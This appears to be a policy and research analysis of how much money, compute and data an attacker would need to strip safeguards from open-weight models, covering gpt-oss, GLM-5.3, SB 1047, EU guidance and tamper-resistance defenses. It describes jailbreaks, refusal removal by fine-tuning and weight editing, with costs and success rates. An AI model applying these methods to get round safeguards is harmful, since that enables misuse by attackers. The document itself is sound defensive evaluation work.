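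Evidence from other models is inconclusive. O'Brien and colleagues built filtered language models that held up well against fine-tuning. However, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning may recover filtered capabilities in models that work on biological sequences. The language models were far smaller than gpt-oss, and the biological models learn from a different kind of data.

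### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) published its own account that October. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but says its conclusions did not change.

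OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and several of these changes improved the test. OpenAI added training data closer to ProtocolQA and reran its models on a corrected version of that benchmark, because the earlier version had overestimated their performance.

In one of its six high-urgency requests, METR asked OpenAI to state how much compute, machine-learning expertise and data access it assumed "low-resource actors" would have. METR counts this as done because the published paper defines a threat model. But that threat model describes only an attacker with a seven-figure budget, which few people would call low-resource. It doesn't mention a hobbyist with $1,000 or a criminal group with $50,000. OpenAI's test covers them only if a result for a rich attacker also holds for poorer ones.

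METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's answers about the capability threshold φ. It asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see that fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but can't check how far it was from the threshold.

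The fine-tuned gpt-oss may not have been far below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It was slightly weaker than o3, which METR describes as close to the threshold because it had beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, missing only on ProtocolQA. In July 2025, the month before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had started treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. But every model OpenAI tested on ProtocolQA scored below even the median expert. If that test carried a lot of weight, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could have been comfortably below the threshold.

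METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. The threat model excludes, for example, a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the weights for others to build on.

### Does the result cover poorer attackers?

One argument for testing with a large budget is that the result also covers smaller budgets. If H(b) is the greatest harmfulness that anyone with budget b could get out of the model, then H can't fall as b rises, because a rich attacker can do whatever a poor one does and leave the rest unspent. So if H is below φ at $5 million, it is also below φ at $1,000, and the developer doesn't need a separate test for hobbyists.

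However, testers observe only h, the harmfulness that one team reached with the methods it tried, and h can be well below H. Suppose a team spends $2 million on reinforcement learning and gets a model to 40 points, below the threshold of 60. If a better scaffold costing $500 would have taken the same model to 65, the team has reported a safe result at $2 million for a model that someone could make dangerous for $500. A null result at a high budget therefore applies to attackers with less money only if the testers spent the money well, which includes trying cheap methods as well as expensive ones.

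The argument also requires other attackers to have fewer resources of every kind, but someone with less money than OpenAI's assumed attacker could have better data. A criminal group with $50,000 and a private collection of working exploits would have data that OpenAI's testers lacked, since the testers' training data contained no zero-days. So would a microbiologist with years of unpublished laboratory notes, though they would still need help with the fine-tuning.

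There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI spent its budget well in biology. The training removed the refusals and raised scores on several tests, and outside experts had suggested improvements beforehand. The main gap is the filtered documents.

The flat cybersecurity scores are harder to interpret because they have two possible explanations. gpt-oss may have had no more hacking ability to bring out, as Wallace and colleagues believe, or their training may have failed to bring it out. They could have checked by running the same procedure on a model known to be better at hacking than it appeared, to see whether the procedure recovered the hidden ability, but they don't describe doing so. The eight-hour experiment by Wei and colleagues gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously, though it used easier puzzles and a different model.

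It therefore seems reasonable to conclude that a hobbyist or a typical criminal group in August 2025 could not have fine-tuned gpt-oss into a High-capability biology model. The conclusion for hacking is weaker, and rests as much on the model's poor general agent skills as on the money OpenAI spent. The model's refusals were easy to remove, and neither result shows that tampering with it was expensive. The release was defensible mainly because the model was not capable enough to cross OpenAI's threshold even without those refusals. A developer whose model crosses the threshold once its refusals are removed could not make the same case, however much it spent on testing.

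The result is also hard to extend to other models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the difference in dangerous capability between the safeguarded and modified versions grew with model size. A test of the 117-billion-parameter gpt-oss is therefore a poor guide to what someone could do with a far larger model such as Kimi K3.

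The comparison with o3 is also out of date. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. An open-weight model just below today's leading closed models in capability would be far more dangerous than one just below o3.

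Even for gpt-oss itself, OpenAI's testers measured only what seven figures could buy in the summer of 2025. The weights people downloaded that year haven't changed, but scaffolds, training methods and public datasets have kept improving, and an attacker can now use the tools of 2026 with the same weights. H(b) for the same model can therefore rise every year without anyone spending more.

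## What other developers and lawmakers assume about attackers

OpenAI gave its seven-figure budget only as an example, but few other developers or lawmakers have published even that much. Meta describes attackers by their skill. Thinking Machines Lab and Moonshot compare a release with the open models people can already download, and Z.ai delayed its weights for two weeks without naming an attacker. Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for modifying a model, but they chose them to decide who is responsible for the modified model.

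### Meta's skill levels

Meta published its first policy on catastrophic AI risks, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, followed in April 2026. Both define chemical and biological risks partly by the skill of the people involved:

- low- and moderate-skill actors who obtain known weapons of medium impact;
- high-skill actors who obtain high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents;
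- high-skill actors who develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

In the 2026 version, the less skilled actors work in "small cells", while the highly skilled ones belong to a "well-resourced group" or a group with "extensive resources". Meta attaches no sum to these phrases. On RAND's scale, "well-resourced" could mean anything from OC3's $1 million to OC5's $1 billion. The skill levels also describe the person who would make the weapon and, as with OpenAI's biology threshold, don't specify who might have restored the model that this person uses.

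Meta doesn't specify an attacker skill level in its cyber thresholds. In 2025 it defined them mainly by the target, such as a corporate network that follows good security practice. The 2026 version puts more weight on what the attacker saves. A model meets the threshold if it contributes substantially to a major break-in at much lower cost, or in much less time, than would be possible without frontier AI. Another scenario covers vulnerabilities in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. These criteria cover the money and time needed to carry out an attack, but not what is needed to restore the model.

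In its 2026 framework, Meta tests safeguards on open-weight models against assumed adversaries who are competent, motivated and able to change a model's behavior through continued training. Meta also commits to training the model in the dangerous domain before publishing weights, to estimate an upper bound on its capabilities. Neither version of the framework states how much compute or data the adversary has. Meta says only that it "may take into account monetary costs" and other barriers, including access to compute. A figure could appear in the reports Meta promises to publish with each frontier release, which will cover the time and resources its evaluators used.

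Meta's framework does include one number that works like a small attacker budget. It gives a model the lowest risk rating for hacking if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple capture-the-flag challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. An attacker working offline can make many more attempts. Under the formula that Wallace and colleagues fitted for OpenAI, a model with a 20% chance on its first attempt and an α of 0.31 would solve about 37% of challenges in ten attempts and 75% in 367. Meta would give this model its lowest rating, even though a patient attacker could raise its score to 75% for a few thousand dollars per challenge. The model might still be harmless, because the challenges are simple. But Meta doesn't justify its choice of ten attempts, which is an assumption about how persistent an attacker would be.

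Meta's example of an acceptance standard for biology is harder to apply to open weights. A model above the lowest risk level would have to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. Fine-tuning removes refusals so easily that a refusal rate measured before release is little evidence of how a downloaded copy will behave. Meta also asks for evidence that safeguards withstand realistic adversaries, but for open weights that depends on how long the adversary keeps training, which the framework does not specify.

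This omission matters more in 2026 than it did in 2025 because Meta has changed how it treats models rated High. The 2025 instruction for these models was "Do not release". The new one is "Deploy with mitigations", provided the mitigations reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also lowered the threshold for a High rating, from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. More models may therefore be rated High, and Meta could release some of them because of their safeguards. If Meta wants to publish the weights of such a model, it will need some idea of the attacker those safeguards have to stop.

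Meta comes closest to excluding an attacker in a passage about drones and other machines, a risk it is still studying. It suggests testing with publicly available scaffolding because it assumes that anyone with highly effective private scaffolding could probably build a specialized model anyway. That assumption is a reason to leave the best-equipped attackers out of B. The same reasoning might apply to biology and hacking, but Meta doesn't extend it to them.

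Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that announced the new framework, adds little about attackers. Meta says it applies the same standards to open, closed and API releases, and tests models before and after adding safeguards. Most of the post is about Muse Spark, a model that Meta runs in its own products and protects partly by monitoring live traffic, a safeguard that an open release would lose.

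### Inkling and the models already available

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026. The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Like OpenAI, the company ran a fine-tuning study aimed at worst-case capabilities. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions variants with suppressed refusals, which testers used to estimate what the model could do on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks without its safeguards. The company has not disclosed how much compute, data or staff time the study used.

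The model card doesn't mention training these variants on new dangerous material, which an attacker would do to restore filtered knowledge. Thinking Machines is interested in such filtering but calls it an open research question, and the card refers only in general terms to removing low-quality data or to advancing "safety or other objectives". So for Inkling, the study is mainly evidence about a cheap attack on refusals.

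Thinking Machines Lab based its decision to release Inkling on how the model compared with existing open models. It also asked whether a harmful capability would be easier to use because Inkling can process images and audio, can be customized, or is easy to access. The company considers it "important but not sufficient" to find that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It also hired outside testers, including the research organization FAR.AI, which tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity.

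A test of marginal risk seems to avoid the need for an attacker budget, because an attacker could spend the same money on either model. It only partly avoids it. Write H_new(b) for the value of H(b) in the new model, and H_old(b) for its value in the most dangerous model already available. The marginal risk at that budget is:

H_new(b) − H_old(b).

Suppose both models reach 50 points after $1,000 of fine-tuning, but after $1 million the old one reaches 55 and the new one 70. A $1,000 test would find no added risk, but a criminal group at the top of OC3 would gain 15 points from the release. Testers therefore still have to choose b, and they should spend that amount on each model. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling performed in line with other open models on the company's internal safety evaluations, but it describes adversarial fine-tuning only for Inkling.

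The cost of running Inkling offers some protection against the poorest attackers. The full version needs 16 H200 chips, which cost about $48 to $64 an hour at the rental prices assumed earlier. A compressed version needs eight, so a hobbyist with $1,000 could run it for 30 to 40 hours, with nothing left for fine-tuning. A customer could also fine-tune the model through Tinker, Thinking Machines' paid service, without renting or managing any chips. The company can monitor use of Tinker and cut off access.

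Thinking Machines says it has not yet produced a complete release standard. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions, and could state an attacker budget there.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing fine-tuning test

Moonshot also compared its model with what was already available, and changed the model as a result. In October 2026 it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Kimi K3, with the weights due by November 4. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot then compared four models on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

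| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the removed material, probably better coding and agent skills. Similarly, OpenAI found that weak general agent skills accounted for most of gpt-oss's hacking failures. The result also suggests a limit to what filtering can do in cybersecurity, because a developer can't remove general coding ability without ruining the product.

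The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from 4.8 points above DeepSeek's open model to 4.7 points below it, so on this test Moonshot met its aim of not extending the frontier. An attacker would have to recover about half of the lost points to match DeepSeek's model, and all of them to lead it by 4.8 points. If the test is a fair measure of hacking ability, restoring the lost points would add little risk beyond what DeepSeek's model already poses, whatever the restoration costs.

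Neither Moonshot nor anyone else appears to have published a test of what fine-tuning restores in K3.1 Pro. Moonshot is unusually well placed to run one because it has trained the model both with and without the removed material, whereas OpenAI had to use a different model, o4-mini, as a rough stand-in for an unfiltered gpt-oss. Moonshot could fine-tune the released version on the removed material and record how much compute it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%, which would directly measure the compute part of C.

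Until someone does this, it is hard to guess the answer from other models. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built resisted fine-tuning well, but they were small and had learned little biology elsewhere. K3.1 Pro still solves four-fifths of the tasks, so an attacker would be improving an existing skill and could use public collections of software vulnerabilities as part of the data. The restoration cost is therefore more likely low than high.

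### GLM-5.3 and the cost of removing its refusals

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's policy of requiring organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

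Delaying a release doesn't raise the restoration cost, since an attacker can wait, but it gives defenders time to find and patch flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. In effect, it planned for attackers who would get past the safeguards, so it did not need to say how much they could spend.

A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that Anthropic tried each variant 50 times. Telling the model a false cover story worked 64% of the time, a method that requires control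 over how the model runs worked 92% of the time, and a copy with its refusals edited out complied every time.

Only the edited copy involves tampering. The cover story costs nothing, needs no technical skill, and succeeds in fewer than two tries on average if attempts are independent. The restoration cost C is what the cheapest method that works well enough for the attacker's purpose costs, so GLM-5.3's was close to zero for many purposes. Paying to edit the weights mainly adds reliability, which matters more to someone who wants an agent to work unattended for hours.

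The much-repeated figure of $1,200 for that editing is an estimate for experienced attackers. According to Vonk's account of Anthropic's report, the work took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400. A footnote estimates that a team that had done it before would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. Both sums assume a price of $2 per GPU-hour and leave out wages. At $3 or $4 per GPU-hour, a first attempt would cost $6,600 to $8,800, and a practiced team would spend $1,800 to $2,400.

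All of these amounts are above RAND's $1,000 ceiling for OC1 and below its $10,000 ceiling for OC2. Even the highest is less than 1% of any seven-figure budget. According to Vonk, the editing reduced the model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, without lowering its score on science questions.

For gpt-oss, cheap removal of refusals was tolerable because the model was not very dangerous without them. GLM-5.3 is much more capable. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. On 100 separate tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 completed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash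 turned a known Chrome bug into a working chain of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention. That run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, so $1,200 would pay for nearly 60 like it.

The measured gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models depends on how persistent evaluators assume the attacker is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI evaluation center at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with about 12% in Anthropic's test. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic scored each attempt separately and counted only complete exploits. The best American model scored 100% in CAISI's test, and CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on a combined measure.

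Vonk points out that Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, has a commercial interest in its conclusion. But others can check the cost of removing the safeguards fairly easily, and modified copies were online within days of the release. How much harm the release has done is a separate and disputed question. CAISI agrees with Anthropic on the general point. In its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that its safeguard tests cover only attacks through prompts, and that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around the safeguards however well the model does on those tests.

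### Laws that set a number

The best-known dollar figure comes from SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month. The bill would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result, as a new covered model, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

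Below that line, the modified model generally counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer's safety plan also had to cover the risks of modifications made after training.

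The bill's drafters used $10 million to divide responsibility between companies, and did not present it as an estimate of what an attacker would spend. But a developer responsible for every modification that costs less than $10 million has good reason to test up to that amount, so the threshold would have worked much like an attacker budget. Ten million dollars is also RAND's ceiling for OC4.

The effective spending threshold was probably higher than $10 million, because a modifier had to exceed both the cost threshold and the threshold for operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, 3 × 10^25 operations would take about 21 million chip-hours and cost $62 million to $83 million. Newer chips do the same work for less, but probably still for more than $10 million. A group that spent $20 million on fine-tuning would therefore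 have produced a derivative, and the original developer would have remained responsible for guarding against it.

SB 1047 would also have left out many open models. The computing for gpt-oss-120b cost less than a tenth of the bill's $100 million minimum, so developers of similar models would have had no duties under it, however cheaply someone could make those models dangerous. Newsom made a similar objection in his veto message, arguing that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as expensive ones. SB 53, the narrower law he signed in 2025, has no separate dollar figure for fine-tuning.

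The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead. For models in the "systemic risk" category, which generally covers those trained with more than 10^25 operations, that threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

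The European threshold, in dollars, rises with the size of the model. For gpt-oss-120b, a third of the original compute would cost $2.1 million to $2.8 million, well within the budget that OpenAI assumed. The substitute threshold for systemic-risk models is roughly $7 million to $9 million, and a third of a 10^26-operation training run would cost about $70 million to $90 million. The LessWrong commenter's budget for China, 1% to 10% of training cost, is always below a third, and all the removal costs reported for GLM-5.3 are far below it.

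For misuse, the guideline matters mainly because of the responsibilities it leaves with the original developer. Criminal groups will not register as providers, and almost every attack that researchers have described uses far too little compute to make the attacker a new provider. The Commission did not present the compute ratio as a measure of danger, and it would be a poor one. Removing a large model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of its training compute and can greatly increase the risk, while a company could spend half the original compute teaching the model Finnish and add little risk.

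### Guidance that names an actor

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also published in July 2025, addresses misuse more directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories agree to test with enough effort to match what realistic misuse actors could get out of the model, and to build safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The Code doesn't specify an amount of money, compute or data for either the tests or the safeguards.

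The word "realistic" can make the test easier as well as harder. The Code notes that some misuse actors might not be able to draw out a model's full capabilities. A developer worried about novices in biology could read this as allowing tests that assume only a novice's skill. That would be reasonable for a closed model but not for open weights, because novices can use copies whose capabilities someone else has restored.

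The Code is more specific about theft. Signatories must name the threat actors their security measures are meant to stop, including company insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. That duty ends for a given model when its developer publishes the weights. Once anyone can download the model, the signatory need only match "realistic" actors. The Code binds only its signatories, and Meta declined to sign.

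The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from January 2025, recommends that developers profile the actors who might misuse a model, including their skills and resources. It leaves developers to decide what resources to assume. This is sensible in general guidance, because the right figure depends on the harm and will go out of date. But two developers could follow the same advice, assume budgets of $1,000 and $10 million, and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

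SB 1047 and the Commission's guidelines therefore give only a number, and the Code and NIST give only a description of the attacker. OpenAI is the only developer that has given both. None of them quantifies the attacker's access to data, including how many examples an attacker could collect and whether they could hire a specialist to write them. For a model protected by filtering, data may be the largest part of the restoration cost.

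| Body | Assumed actor | Compute | Data | Public figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Expert team that cannot train an equivalent model | Seven figures in US dollars, as an example | Can collect it in the dangerous domain; no amount | Yes, for compute |
| Meta | Weapon makers of low to high skill; for open weights, an adversary who can continue training | Not stated | Not stated | No |
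| Thinking Machines Lab, for Inkling | None named; worst-case fine-tuning | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Moonshot, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | None named | Not stated | Cyberattack material removed; no estimate of the cost of replacing it | No |
| Z.ai, for GLM-5.3 | None named | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Anyone who fine-tunes the model | 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Not stated | Yes, to assign responsibility |
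| European Commission guidelines | Anyone who modifies the model | One third of the original training compute | Not stated | Yes, to assign responsibility |
| EU Code of Practice | Realistic misuse actors | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| NIST draft guidance | Actors whom the developer profiles | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | No |

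## Attack budgets in tamper-resistance research

Researchers who study tamper resistance usually give the attacker a budget, but they measure it in training steps, examples or tokens and seldom in money. A developer can't tell from "5,000 steps" whether a model would withstand a hobbyist with $1,000 or a criminal group with $1 million. At ordinary rental prices, the largest attacks on three of the best-known defenses cost roughly 20 cents to $100 in computing, well below either sum.

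### From 10,000 examples to 10,000 steps

The 10,000-example test that the LessWrong commenter called tiny appears to be the one that Rosati and colleagues ran in 2024 on a defense called Representation Noising. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat so that harmful text would produce something close to random noise inside the model, so that an attacker would have little to recover. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that after training on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, the model still refused more than 90% of the harmful questions in a separate test. Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who changed the weights more at each step could break the defense.

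Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, raised the figure to 5,000 steps. They assumed an attacker with "reasonable compute limits", for which they suggested 1,000 to 5,000 steps. They also assumed the attacker would not use a large fraction of the compute needed to pre-train the model, since someone with that much could train a model without safeguards.

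Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts by scrambling the model's internal response to hazardous text, much as Representation Noising does. The developer then repeatedly simulates short attacks of up to 64 steps, adjusting the weights each time so that the simulated attacks fail. The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and attacked the result in 28 ways. Two of the biology attacks ran for 5,000 steps, and the other 26 attacks ran for 1,000.

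"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" measured the outcome with WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, and the unprotected model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. Across the 28 attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, while models protected by earlier methods averaged 57% to 60%. The protection also lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 67.3% to 54.9%. Two of the attacks, which trained only a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, defeated the protection.

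A year later, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. They compared this with ten earlier studies of attempts to restore dual-use biology knowledge, in which the longest attacks ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. The attack was very large for the field, but O'Brien and colleagues say it is not much training in absolute terms.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

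Qi and colleagues reran some of the attacks on Representation Noising and TAR, using the protected models and code that the original teams had released. The Representation Noising code kept the training examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues randomized the order, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training settings, the most successful run left the model about as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack.

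A later study repeated three of the attacks on TAR five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the other brought the biology score back to about 45%. In the new runs, the best score for each attack exceeded 60%. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, so the original team had reported its results accurately but had not run the attacks often enough to see how much the scores varied.

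These results matter for the attacker budget because someone who has downloaded a model can try again after a failed run. Five 1,000-step runs use as many steps as one 5,000-step run, which TAR withstood in its original tests. The comparison is loose because the attacks used different training texts, but it suggests that several short attempts can succeed where one long attempt fails, a possibility that a claim of resistance to 5,000 steps doesn't rule out.

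Qi and colleagues got an early version of the TAR model to score above 45% on the biology questions without further training, by presenting the questions in a chat format. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge was still there, because O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same test. A later version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it handled harmless biology questions badly.

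Representation Noising and TAR also failed when Qi and colleagues trained the models on harmless text. A hundred ordinary examples undid much of Representation Noising's effect, and biology text that TAR was designed to leave alone restored much of the hazardous knowledge it was supposed to remove. Harmless text can't teach a model hazardous facts, so the facts must have remained in the weights. An attacker would have had to pay for some computing but not for specialist data.

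Tamirisa and colleagues summarized their 28 attacks by an average, which is the wrong statistic for a restoration-cost threshold because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Twenty of the 28 also trained on the same collection of text with different settings. Their results included two successful attacks, which used a form of training that generally needs less memory than the kind used in the failed attacks.

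Qi and colleagues suggest stating tamper-resistance claims the way safe manufacturers do. A TL-15 safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover an expert with better tools or more time, and a buyer can decide whether that protection is enough. An equivalent claim for an open-weight model would specify the kinds of tampering, the amount of compute and data, and the number of attempts the model can withstand.

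*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has since tested many more models in a standard way, applying nine attacks to 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, including TAR. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than 10%. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but had lost much of their ability to help.

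Every model failed at least one of TamperBench's nine attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests, the worst result for each model was above 0.74. Repeating the whole search on one model would take 360 trials. If each trial cost a dollar, the search would cost $360, which even a hobbyist at the bottom of RAND's scale could afford. TamperBench measured refusals, though, so its results provide little evidence about filtered knowledge.

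Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the published literature. Defenders often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but as of early 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no method that had withstood more than several hundred steps when other people attacked it. The methods that lasted longest also tended to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

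That judgment concerns safeguards that developers add after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models may well be stronger, since harmless text undid other defenses in experiments but had no effect on these models. But the figure of 10,000 steps comes from the team that built the models, and they think other attacks could probably recover more. The sources are also less independent than they look, because Stephen Casper helped lead both the filtering study and the survey and co-wrote *TamperBench*.

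### Converting steps into dollars

To estimate what a training run costs, one can start from the number of arithmetic operations it requires. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, this gives 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's advertised peak, would take about 9 hours. That would cost about $22 at $2.50 an hour, or $26 to $35 at the three or four dollars an hour assumed so far.

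The same assumptions can be applied to the two earlier defenses, TAR and Representation Noising. A batch in the TAR attacks usually held 64 passages of up to 256 tokens, so 5,000 steps used up to about 82 million tokens. The figure of 250 tokens per example for the Representation Noising test is a guess.

| Defense | Model size (parameters) | Largest attack | Tokens | Operations | Computing cost |
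|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Noising | 7 billion | 10,000 examples, one pass | About 2.5 million | 1 × 10^17 | $0.18 |
| TAR | 8 billion | 5,000 steps | About 82 million | 4 × 10^18 | $7 |
| Filtered training data | 6.9 billion | 10,000 steps | About 300 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | $22 |

On the same assumptions, the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues consider the limit under outside testing would cost about a dollar. A budget of $1 million, the low end of OpenAI's seven-figure example for gpt-oss, would buy 400,000 chip-hours, or about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 46,000 times as much compute as the filtered models withstood.

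The real cost is probably higher than $22. O'Brien and colleagues reported 17 hours on two H200 chips, which is 34 chip-hours, or $85 at $2.50 per chip-hour. It is unclear from their wording whether the 17 hours cover one attack or all four of their runs. If they cover all four, each run took 8.5 chip-hours, almost exactly what the formula predicts. If they cover one, the attack needed about four times as much computing as predicted.

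A gap of that size would not be surprising, because the formula leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data, loading the model and running tests during training. Training software also often repeats some calculations to save memory. O'Brien and colleagues measured a factor of about 8.3 when pre-training their models, compared with 6 in the formula. Either way, the result agrees with Casper and colleagues' estimate of "tens of dollars".

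Larger models cost more to attack, but perhaps less than their size suggests. Hadley's figure of under $200 for removing the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model is plausible on this arithmetic, since ten times as many parameters need about ten times as much computing for each token. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token. Inkling uses 41 billion, so training it on 300 million tokens would take about 51 chip-hours and cost around $130. The real cost would be higher, because an attacker would have to rent many chips at once to hold the model in memory and would probably use them inefficiently.

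The price of a finished run also leaves out the experiments before it. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, for example, took nearly four times as many chip-hours as the company thought a practiced team would need. A hobbyist who paid $85 for each attempt and failed ten times before succeeding would spend $935, which is close to RAND's $1,000 ceiling for that class. The attack is still affordable, but the margin is much smaller than it appears from the $22 figure.

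Even with generous allowances for waste, the published tests don't show that computing costs alone would stop any attacker on RAND's scale. Even if the filtered models withstand $22 or $85 worth of training, an attack that stopped at 10,000 steps doesn't show whether they would fail at $100 or withstand $1,000 worth.

Extra steps also add little to the total cost of an attack once the attacker has prepared everything else. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the code, chips and skill to run thousands more. If an attacker spends $500 on preparation and $22 for every 10,000 steps, an attack of 100 steps costs $500.22 and one of 10,000 steps costs $522. Making the model resist a hundred times as many steps therefore raises the attacker's cost by only about 4%.

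### Why researchers use such small budgets

Defenders need computing resources to build the defense as well as to attack it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch under a computing contract worth $476,000, and they attribute the modest size of their training runs to financial and logistical limits. TAR needs less compute, but its developers still had to use eight A100 chips to train the model while simulating attacks throughout. They limited each simulated attack to 64 steps, partly because longer ones would have taken too much time, even though these appeared to make the defense stronger.

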